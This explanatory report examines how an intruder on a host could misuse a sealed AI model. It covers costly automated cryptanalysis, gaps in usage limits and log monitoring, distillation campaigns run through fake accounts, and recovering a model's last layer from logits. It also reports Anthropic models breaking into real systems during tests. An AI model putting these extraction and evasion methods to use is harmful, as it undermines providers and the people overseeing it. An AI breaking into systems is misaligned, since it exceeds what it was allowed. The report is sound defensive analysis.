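According to The Hacker News (2026), the model took about 60 hours to develop and check the attack, using several agents at once. One researcher, who was not a specialist in this branch of cryptography, gave it occasional guidance on managing the project. Anthropic puts the cost at roughly $100,000 in usage fees, or about $1,700 an hour.

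This answer would have been of little use to a criminal, because nobody was relying on HAWK yet and the full-size versions remain impractical to break. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the attack's code ran in a few hours, but only against a weakened version that HAWK's designers had published as a challenge. The attack did undermine the reason for using HAWK, since its one advantage was efficiency and making up for the lost strength would use up much of that. The same post points out that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a good combination of known tools. That is worrying because other systems may have similar weaknesses that no one has had the time to look for.

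HAWK is also a success that the company chose to publish, so a typical success may cost more. If only one run in ten found anything, each discovery would cost about $1 million. The true success rate is not public. But the same post reports a second discovery at about the same cost, an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* puts the improvement over earlier attacks at 200 to 800 times. The new attack does not threaten the full cipher. Two such results at that price make a very low success rate less likely.

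Even $1 million would be cheap for a secret weakness in a system that governments or banks rely on. Finding flaws in ordinary software seems to take far less effort than finding them in cryptography, judging by the engineers who had their exploits by morning.

It is hard to set a usage limit that would prevent this. Anthropic set aside $100 million in usage credits for Project Glasswing. Split evenly among about 50 organisations, that is $2 million each, enough for 20 runs the size of the HAWK one. A limit high enough for the partners' work will therefore also leave room for an intruder using a partner's account to carry out such runs. The Discord group had access for at least two weeks, or 336 hours, long enough for five such runs in a row if the account had allowed that rate of use.

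Limits on how much data can leave the hardware matter even less here. A full description of an attack on a signature scheme might take a few dozen pages, perhaps a hundred kilobytes of text, and an exploit can be shorter. A cap low enough to prevent an attacker from smuggling out terabytes of weights would not noticeably delay either one.

A spending limit can slow the intruder down. With a limit of $1,000 a day, the HAWK run would have taken 100 days instead of two and a half. But the extra time helps only if somebody notices the intruder before the run finishes.

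### Staying connected

The best argument for sealing is that an intruder needs continued access to use the model. Anthropic could end the April access by revoking it, but that would not have stopped someone who had copied the weights from using them. If the group really did stick to simple websites to avoid notice, even the possibility of monitoring changed how they used the model.

The owner can also search past records, as Anthropic did after its models broke into real computer systems during tests that an outside partner had set up. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It then came across a fourth that the search had missed, and widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This review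 found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

No owner could do this for a stolen copy. But the fourth incident dated from January, and Anthropic did not find it until August. An intruder whose requests look unremarkable could presumably go unnoticed in the records for just as long.

Sometimes there are no records to search. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to use Fable 5. Many businesses would prefer that Anthropic keep none of their requests. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a system for them that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention. The monitoring can catch an intruder in the act, but if it doesn't, an investigator will have much less evidence to work with.

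The records are also unreliable if an intruder controls the host, because he can edit them, as the one at DigiNotar probably did. An intruder with a client's login leaves accurate records under the client's name, which benefits LLMjacking operators. Closing that account stops him only until he finds another, and Symantec's decoy showed that many people try stolen keys.

The effect of revoking an intruder's access depends on what he wanted. If he wanted one exploit, he may have had it after the first night, and revoking his access two weeks later would be too late. If he needs the model for months to run an attack and adapt it as the victims respond, he loses the model when the owner closes the account.

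## Harvesting outputs to train another model: the distillation campaigns reported in 2026

An intruder who expects to lose his access can use the remaining time for distillation, which means training a weaker model of his own on the sealed model's answers. Developers call the original model the teacher and the model trained on its answers the student.

Developers regularly distil their own models. For example, Google distils its cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, as the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee in April.

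There seems to be no public case of an intruder distilling a sealed model from its host. But in 2026, Anthropic and then the US government accused Chinese companies of distilling American models from outside on a huge scale, mostly through fake accounts. Those campaigns are the best available guide to how useful harvested answers are for training another model.

### From questions to a trained student

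A distiller starts by choosing prompts. Training a student model to repair software, for example, requires many thousands of faulty programs, varied enough to cover the subject and hard enough to teach the model something. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in *How distillation is used today* (2026) that getting the prompts is now often the hardest part, especially prompts that come with a working environment, such as a program and its tests, in which the student can practise later.

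The distiller then sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the outputs. Current models usually work through a problem in writing before they answer. This writing, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, is very good training material, so many companies hide it from customers or show them only a summary.

Next, the attacker filters out wrong answers and near-duplicates. A program can check most code and mathematics, but other subjects need a person or another model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.

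The training is called supervised fine-tuning. The student reads the prompt and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and predicts the next token. Training then adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's token more likely, and repeats this for each token in the answer. If x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training reduces the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over all the tokens, where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's token.

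The original distillation method, from 2015, trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A customer who receives only text can't do that, as Lambert explains in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects.

The teacher can also grade the student's work. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts each problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely, so the distiller needs a way to tell which attempts succeeded. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that it takes a capable model to judge whether a large program still has all its features after conversion to another programming language, unlike checking that 1 + 2 = 3. A distiller can have the teacher score attempts that are this hard to judge.

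Grading requires live access because the student model produces new attempts throughout training, and the teacher model can score them only while the distiller is connected to it.

### The campaigns against Claude

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

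Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. The companies got around this through proxy services, which run networks of false accounts and resell access. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

MiniMax had the most exchanges, over 13 million, and concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot had over 3.4 million, on a wider range of subjects that included data analysis and operating a computer. DeepSeek had about 150,000. Some of its prompts asked Claude to grade answers against written criteria, and others asked for harmless-sounding replies to questions that Chinese censors would object to.

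DeepSeek also gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to them. Moonshot tried something similar later in its campaign. Both apparently wanted a substitute for the reasoning traces that Anthropic does not show.

Few individual requests would have looked suspicious. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning, which any business might send. Tens of thousands of variations on that prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts are much more unusual. DeepSeek's accounts synchronized their traffic and shared payment methods. Anthropic also compared IP addresses and other request metadata, and some other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles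 of senior staff.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic competes with all three companies, and its post gives conclusions rather than the underlying logs. Still, the figures are specific, and Anthropic was working from its own host's records, which nobody was editing. The owner of a compromised host would lack that advantage. Limits on individual accounts would probably have done little to stop the campaigns, because sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts come to about 670 each, a modest number for a programmer who uses Claude every day.

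Anthropic did not publish a token count. Lambert estimated in Interconnects that the harvest came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, nearly all of it from MiniMax and Moonshot, if each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. That range is his assumption, and nobody outside the companies can check it. Applied to each company's exchanges, it gives:

| Company | Exchanges | Tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange |
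|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |

These are large amounts for this kind of training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates in *What went into training DeepSeek R1* that DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion tokens of supervised data for R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, and Epoch assumed they averaged 8,000 tokens each. The harvest from Claude would be 23 to 63 times as large.

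A third of the harvest would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times R1's data. CNAS therefore overstates the difference when it writes that even a third would exceed R1's data by orders of magnitude. The companies also took very unequal shares, and DeepSeek's was probably smaller than the data it used for R1.

### The advisory of September 2026

In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, repeated the accusation and extended it to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. They write in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

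The agencies say the companies design their operations to keep working when providers interfere. The companies spread their requests over several cloud providers and resellers, and their software switches to another route when a provider blocks one. They also test the quality of the answers in case a provider is deliberately degrading them, since the agencies advise American companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation.

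Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile. It lists models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and an earlier model, V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after the first releases of both DeepSeek models. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but they do not say so.

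The agencies also state that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert had argued the opposite a month earlier in *How distillation is used today*, saying that Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on K3. The agencies may have evidence he lacked, but they published no quantities or dates that would settle the disagreement.

Their main conclusion is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. In the public text, they infer this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication. But scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, even if a student model can learn very little from a lot of text.

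### What a student learns

Experiments give a more direct measure. In the best-known one, DeepSeek trained several smaller Qwen2.5 models on text from its R1 model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results on AIME (a mathematics competition), MATH (competition problems) and GPQA (difficult science questions). Sizes are in billions of parameters, or weights. R1 has 671 billion in all, but its size here counts only those used to produce each token.

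| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within about ten points of its teacher on every test. The smallest did well on MATH but fell far behind on the other two. Its GPQA score was not much better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

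Epoch AI also estimated that, without distillation, a developer would need several times more computing to match the distilled models' scores on GPQA, and at least hundreds of times more on MATH. This gap suggests that the estimate depends heavily on the choice of test. From broader sets of tests, Epoch tentatively guessed that distillation cuts the computing needed several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage in computing but not close it. It also warned that distilled models may do better on well-known tests than in general use.

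Smaller experiments show that a teacher model's full reasoning traces are much more useful for training than its final answers alone. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (February 2026) trained three small models on one or the other, then tested them on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Llama-3.2-3B scored 57.7% after training on traces and 5.2% after training on answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 74.9% and 6.1%, respectively. Training on answers alone probably taught the models to reply without working through the problem.

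*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports a similar test with commercial teachers. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.76% on GSM8K before training and 3.43% after training on questions and answers. Training on traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 mini raised its score to between 52% and 55%. Traces helped much less on the harder MATH problems, where the model scored 11% with questions and answers and between 12% and 16% with traces. A model that small apparently can't learn much more on MATH from any of these teachers.

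Hiding the traces therefore helps, but these numbers may overstate how much. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another model expanded the short summaries that customers can see into full-length reasoning. After reinforcement learning, student models trained on these expansions performed nearly as well as those trained on the real traces. A distiller with enough computing power of their own can make up for much of what the provider hides.

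Agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, are harder to teach from saved text. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) points out that once a student model takes a different action from the one in the teacher's log, the log may have no record of the resulting situation, and so no example for the student to follow.

Newer methods deal with this by letting the student act on its own while learning from the teacher. *ActionOPD* (2026) describes one that transfers the teacher's choices of action rather than its exact words. With two teachers and two sizes of student, the method raised average scores on four tests by 3.3 to 6.9 percentage points in 100 training steps. The stronger teacher produced better students at both sizes.

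The distillation method can matter as much as access to the teacher. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model trains on tasks with advice from a teacher whose internals are hidden, and is then tested without the teacher. The full method scored 59.8. Training the student just to imitate the responses it had given with advice scored 55.4, and letting it consult the teacher without the distillation step scored 47.5.

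### The main reason, or one factor

A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. AsiaOne carries both accounts and also reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at talks in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitment.

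Their defence is partly right. American companies distil models too, and Elon Musk has testified that his company xAI distilled OpenAI's models to at least some extent (Sokhansanj, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, 2026). Later in July, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). Distillation is standard, but that does not answer the complaint about false accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict using their models' output to train competing models.

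The gap between open and closed models doesn't show how much distillation contributed. Epoch AI found that the best models with downloadable weights, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Distillation would produce a short lag like this, but so would good engineering. CNAS, which considers the threat serious, concedes that measuring the effect directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the harvested data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It argues instead that well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market would not make this effort unless it helped them. That is a fair reason to think distillation has some benefit, but it doesn't show how large the benefit is.

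DeepSeek made the fewest requests to Claude of the three companies and still has some of the strongest models in China, as Sokhansanj notes. This complicates the official's view, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because Anthropic counted only the requests it detected and could not see what DeepSeek took from other companies.

Lambert gives a better reason for doubt, which is that much of a new model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning, where the student has to generate its own attempts on its owner's chips. Harvested answers mainly give the student a good start. He also reports in *How distillation is used today* that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, which fits poorly with *ActionOPD*'s result. Both may be right, because Lambert is describing large, mixed training recipes and the *ActionOPD* experiment compared only two teachers.

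On the public evidence, it is safer to describe distillation as "one factor", though it could be a large one. A developer that saves even two-thirds of its computing in some areas can use the savings elsewhere, and a company new to a field probably gains the most.

### What an intruder on the host could add

The distillers in these campaigns were dishonest customers. They had to open, pay for and replace accounts, and Anthropic identified them partly by their payment methods and IP addresses. Where encryption ends at the host, an intruder there can probably avoid all of this by sending prompts under the names of real clients. The intruder could then be detected only by the content and quantity of the requests.

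An intruder who can read the traffic may not need to send any prompts, because he can copy each client's question and the model's answer. This adds no load to the hardware and leaves no unusual requests in the records. It also supplies what Lambert calls the hardest part to get, since paying customers' prompts are real problems they wanted solved. The intruder can't choose the subject, and many of the prompts will be dull or repetitive, but he can filter them later. End-to-end encryption prevents this kind of copying.

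The sealed hardware generates the whole reasoning trace before it writes the answer. An intruder can read the original trace if a program on the host removes or summarises it, but he sees only what a customer sees if the attested code inside the enclave does this. For the small models in the February experiment, having traces rather than bare answers added 26 to 69 points on GSM8K. The intruder's advantage would be smaller over a customer who sees summaries, since summaries lose less than bare answers do.

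A host may also run models that the company has not released. Outside distillers can start only when a model goes on sale, and MiniMax redirected its traffic within a day when a new model came out. An intruder on the host could start months earlier, and would gain the most from a model as far ahead of its public rivals as Mythos Preview was.

Sokhansanj wrote in July about whether American law treats distillation as theft. He found no evidence that outside distillers were getting complete hidden reasoning, records of agents' internal steps or token probabilities. He argued that a trade-secret claim against them is weak because they receive the same kind of output as any customer. An intruder on the host might get the hidden material, and the case would then be different.

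Others disagree with his description. CNAS writes that carefully written prompts can still trick American models into revealing their reasoning, and Lambert says that distillers do get reasoning tokens from these services. Anthropic's account falls in between, describing attempts to have Claude reconstruct its reasoning, which may differ from the steps the model took. If outsiders already get genuine traces in quantity, the intruder's extra access is worth less.

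In one respect, an intruder is worse off than the people who ran these campaigns. They drew on several providers' entire fleets of machines, whereas he has only the output of the hosts he controls and has to share it with paying customers.

### A week or half a year

Suppose, for illustration, that a compromised host produces 10,000 tokens a second across all its clients, or 864 million a day. An intruder who captured all that output would match the estimated 6.4 billion tokens of R1's supervised data, about 26 gigabytes of text, in about 7.4 days. Matching the low estimate for the 2026 campaigns, 150 billion tokens, would take about 174 days, and the high estimate, 400 billion, would take about 463.

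An attacker who had to submit his own prompts could hardly use the machine's full output without being noticed. With a tenth of it, he would need 74 days instead of 7.4. Adobe's intruders went undiscovered for seven weeks after their first signature. In that time he would collect about 4.2 billion tokens, less than the estimate for R1. That estimate is uncertain, though. Epoch AI's later article assumes 5,000 tokens per example instead of 8,000, and puts the data needed to distil R1 at about 4 billion tokens.

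Using the sealed model as a grader would be slower. Epoch AI estimated that one phase of R1's reinforcement learning generated about two trillion tokens of attempted answers, though the true figure could plausibly be half that. DeepSeek scored many of these answers with simple rules. If an intruder had the sealed model grade a similar number of tokens, and the host could process input ten times faster than it generates output, the job would take about eight months, and the intruder would have to stay connected throughout.

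These times depend on the amount of text harvested, which is a poor guide to how much ability the student gains. R1's 6.4 billion tokens worked because DeepSeek used them to train V3, which had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 2,000 times as many. The supervised data mostly taught V3 to make better use of what it already knew. An intruder who trains a weak model on the same harvest can't expect the same result, as the smallest Qwen student shows.

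The contents of the outputs matter too. A thousand solutions to problems the student model already gets right add almost nothing, while a few thousand in a field it hasn't been trained on may help a lot. Lambert writes in Interconnects that researchers have often seen a particular teacher's outputs make a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. A single-token verdict from a grader may affect the training more than a page of text.

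*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* recommends reporting how much of the gap between student and teacher the training has closed. If the teacher scores 80 on a test and the student improves from 40 to 60, training has closed half the gap. Calculating this requires testing the student before and after training. An owner who discovers a harvest can count the tokens taken if the records are intact, but can't test the student because it is on the intruder's computer.

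## What raw output scores reveal: the 2024 recovery of a model's last layer

An intruder on the host can read the logits, the raw scores for every token in the model's vocabulary, if the sealed hardware sends them to the host and lets it choose the next token. In March 2024, two research teams showed that such scores reveal some of the weights.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the entire last layer of two commercial OpenAI models for under $20, using only the public interface. According to the team's blog post of the same name (2024), they discovered the method in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial models. They warned the affected companies in December and published in March, after Google and OpenAI had changed their interfaces.

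### From scores to weights

A model's earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the hidden vector. The results are the logits, which a function called softmax turns into probabilities.

The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden vector. Meta's LLaMA 65B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden vector of 8,192 numbers. It calculates all 32,000 logits from those 8,192 numbers, so the logits can't vary independently.

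In a toy model with four tokens and a hidden size of two, the logit for token D on the first prompt is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt 2, hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt 3, hidden vector (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| D | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

An attacker who sees only the logits notices that the third column is the first minus the second, and that he can also build the column for any further prompt from the first two. The smallest number of columns from which he can build all the others is called the rank. Here the rank is two, which is the hidden size.

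The first two columns also contain a distorted copy of W. Read across, they give A as (3, 1), B as (1, 2), C as (4, 3) and D as (5, 0). As in the true weights, C is A plus B, and D is twice A minus B. The copy is W multiplied by an unknown two-by-two matrix, G. The attacker can't determine G from logits alone, because a model with these distorted weights and correspondingly altered hidden vectors would produce the same scores.

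Computers round their numbers, so real columns never combine this neatly. The attacker therefore uses singular value decomposition to write the stacked logits Q as UΣVᵀ. U and V hold directions, and Σ holds the strength of each direction, from largest to smallest. With hidden size h, the first h strengths are substantial and the rest are rounding noise, so he finds h by looking for the sharp drop, then discards the noise. Since Q is W times the matrix H of hidden vectors, UΣ = QV = W(HV). UΣ is therefore W times an unknown h-by-h matrix, as in the toy example.

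### Getting the scores through a public interface

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial interface that returned complete logits. OpenAI's interface returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to discourage a word.

The team used a large bias, B, to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside the token R that was already the likeliest. Softmax divides every token's value by the same total, which cancels out when two tokens are compared. For each token i, this gives

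log pᵢ − log p_R − B = zᵢ − z_R,

where p is the probability that the interface reports and z is the original logit. Each query thus reveals four logits relative to R. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one complete set takes 25,000 queries, according to Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, who found the same weakness independently.

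Carlini and colleagues first tested the mathematics on six models with public weights. Their estimate of the hidden size was within one of the true value for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 directions at its usual numerical precision. They then tested five of OpenAI's commercial models with the company's permission.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the layer |
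|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five sizes. The team recovered the whole layer only for ada and babbage. After they corrected for G, the typical error in a weight was at most 0.0007. They later deleted the data.

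Finlayson and colleagues estimated a hidden size of 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo. This estimate is less certain because the drop they measured came between 4,600 and 4,650. They assumed that the true size was a power of two and that corrupted outputs explained the excess.

Google and OpenAI responded by limiting customers' ability to combine biases with log-probabilities in the same query. The attack still works but takes more queries. An attacker who sees only the chosen token can raise another token's bias until the model chooses that one instead, and the bias required reveals the gap between the two tokens' logits. The team's best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available. Anthropic had never offered biases, so its models were not exposed.

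### Why the method stops at one layer

The last layer of LLaMA 65B has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the model. In the 7-billion-weight version, the last layer is about 2% of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer, although knowing the hidden size helps competitors estimate the size of the whole model.

The method works because the last layer only multiplies and adds. Earlier layers also apply nonlinear functions, which distort the linear structure that the rank calculation depends on. According to the team's post, even one such function would break the attack. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) still described learning about the layer underneath as the hard question.

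However, attackers can narrow down G. Most models scale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, which puts all hidden vectors on a sphere. Multiplying by W stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and an attacker who fits an ellipsoid to the logits can work out G except for a rotation. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta did this for a model with a million weights and a hidden size of 64. They considered it infeasible for commercial models because the work grows with the sixth power of the hidden size. A hidden size of 4,096 would take about 69 billion (64⁶) times as much work.

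That much computation may be within a government's reach. The sixth power of 4,096 is about 5 × 10²¹, and training a large model takes more arithmetic than that, though fitting the ellipsoid would also need an enormous amount of memory. The attacker would still recover only one layer, and Carlini and colleagues proved that no number of queries can reveal the remaining rotation.

### What a host gets with every token

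To recover the last layer of a model with a hidden size of 4,096, an outside customer needs more than 4,096 complete sets of logits. Each set takes 25,000 queries, so the total is over 100 million. A host that receives full logits gets a complete set with every token the model generates.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest collecting about 1,000 more sets of scores than the hidden size, so about 5,100 tokens should be enough. A host that handles 10,000 tokens a second would process that many in about half a second of ordinary traffic. The intruder would not have to send any requests, so a quota on requests would not affect him.

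Logits can also expose the clients' data. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that a full set of probabilities contains all the information in the final hidden vector, and uses this to reconstruct hidden prompts.

Even a few scores reveal more than the answer does. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures of simple objects and asked whether a particular object, such as a blue sphere, was present. They trained simple classifiers to infer other facts about the picture from the scores for the first word of the answer. With several hundred of Qwen3-VL-8B's scores, a classifier identified the object's colour 85% of the time, against 12% by chance. With only the top 20 scores, it was right 48% of the time. The paper reports that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models give customers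 the top 20.

### Training a student on scores

Logits are also useful for distillation because they show the student how probable the teacher found every token, including the ones it didn't output. A second word might have been nearly as likely, for instance, while a third made no sense. Training minimizes −Σ q(v) log p(v) over every token v in the vocabulary, where q is the teacher's probability and p is the student's, instead of −log p(y) for the output token y alone. Each example therefore carries more information, but evidence is mixed on whether students learn much more from it.

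*Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much student models can learn from a teacher model's output scores (logits). Training on school mathematics raised the test score of the teacher, a small Qwen model, from 4.0% to 44.6%. Students that started from the same untrained model recovered 12% of that gain when they saw only the teacher's highest logits, and 56% when they saw all of them.

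Students trained on 2,000 of the teacher's written solutions, however, recovered 96%. The students trained on logits saw scores only for the questions and never saw a worked solution, so this result doesn't show that text is better than logits for the same answer. Students given both text and logits recovered 103%. They scored only slightly higher on the test than students given text alone, 45.7% against 43.0%, and the students given both had also trained on general text from Wikipedia. Text alone had left little room for improvement.

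On programming, students trained on all the logits did no better than those trained on only the highest ones (44% and 46%), while students trained on text recovered the full gain. Nie and colleagues did not test training on the teacher's answers with full logits for every token, which a host would have. That should work at least as well as text, but the experiment doesn't show how much better. The students also had an unusual advantage because they started from the same weights as the teacher.

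There is a theoretical reason for caution about exposing full logits. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) studied tables of a model's log-probabilities for many beginnings and continuations of a text. In real models, these tables seem to have approximately low rank. The paper proved that an efficient algorithm can learn any model with this property by querying its logits. The learned model would behave similarly to the original but would not have its weights. An algorithm that is efficient in theory can still be far too slow for a commercial model, so the proof does not amount to a working attack.

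### Choosing the token inside the seal

The simplest protection is to choose each token inside the sealed hardware and release only text. The attested code computes the probabilities, samples a token from them, and discards the scores. This also means far less data has to leave the hardware. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per score, the scores for each token of text take up 200 kilobytes, while the text takes up about four bytes.

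The random numbers used to choose tokens also have to be generated inside the sealed system. A sampler usually divides the range from 0 to 1 into slices, one per token, each as wide as that token's probability, and picks the slice that contains a random number. An intruder who could supply that number and repeat the same prompt could find the edges of the slices and calculate the probabilities from them.

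An attacker who can't control the random numbers used in sampling can still estimate common tokens' probabilities by sending the same prompt many times. After 10,000 draws, he would know a 10% probability to within about half a percentage point. But a token with a probability of one in a billion would almost never appear, and recovering the last layer requires logits for thousands of tokens, most of them unlikely.

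Accepting biases would undo much of this protection. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that an interface that accepts biases can leak more than the differences between logits. Computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones, so whether a tiny bias changes the chosen token can depend on the size of the logits. An attacker who knows roughly what range the logits fall in can recover the exact logits of two tokens with at most 52 queries. Subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias suppresses this extra leak, but the differences still leak. Sealed hardware should therefore refuse arbitrary biases. Carlini and colleagues suggest letting customers submit a list of forbidden tokens instead, which keeps some of the usefulness of biases and blocks the attack Carlini and colleagues developed.

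Honest users lose useful features in either case. Programmers use biases to control a model's style or force its output into a fixed format, and they use probabilities to judge how confident the model is. The sealed code could replace some of these features by enforcing common formats itself or returning a rough confidence score, but the owner would have to build and attest each replacement.

Customers also lose a way to check what they are paying for, because full logits can reveal that a provider has quietly changed its model. Finlayson and colleagues found in 2025 that a single complete set of logits could be used to identify which of several models had produced it. In their 2024 paper, Finlayson and colleagues argued that such benefits outweighed the harm to providers, but they were considering customers who reconstruct logits through thousands of queries. The balance is different for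 a host that would receive every logit automatically. Attestation could replace part of this check if the signed fingerprint covered the weights as well as the code, though customers would need other evidence that the hardware sampled tokens correctly.

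## Changing a sealed model through fine-tuning

A fine-tuning command changes a sealed model's weights, unlike running the model, collecting its answers or reading its logits. OpenAI and Microsoft both sell fine-tuning as a service, so a sealed model built for paying customers might well support it too.

### Training a model the customer never sees

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the usual procedure. A customer chooses a base model and uploads a file of at least 10 example prompts with the answers the model should give. OpenAI trains the model on its own machines. The customer never receives any weights, only an identifier to include in later requests.

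Fine-tuning trains the model in the same way as distillation, but uses the customer's example answers instead of a teacher model's. In a sealed system, attested code inside the enclave would have to run this training.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, new customers lost access in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. In an email quoted by the software company Tessl, OpenAI said newer models follow instructions so well that fewer customers need fine-tuning. The quoted reasons are cost and convenience, not safety. Microsoft still offers fine-tuning for several OpenAI models, including GPT-5 in a private preview. Neither company offers fine-tuning for OpenAI's newest models, so outside researchers have had to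 experiment on older ones.

### Adapters and complete copies

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and it produces a second model as large as the first. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra numbers called an adapter. Where the base model would use a matrix of weights W, the adapted model uses

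W + (α/r)BA.

B is a tall, thin matrix with r columns, A is a short, wide matrix with r rows, and α scales the adapter's effect. If W is 8,192 by 8,192 and r is 8, W has about 67 million weights and the adapter has 131,072, or 0.2% as many.

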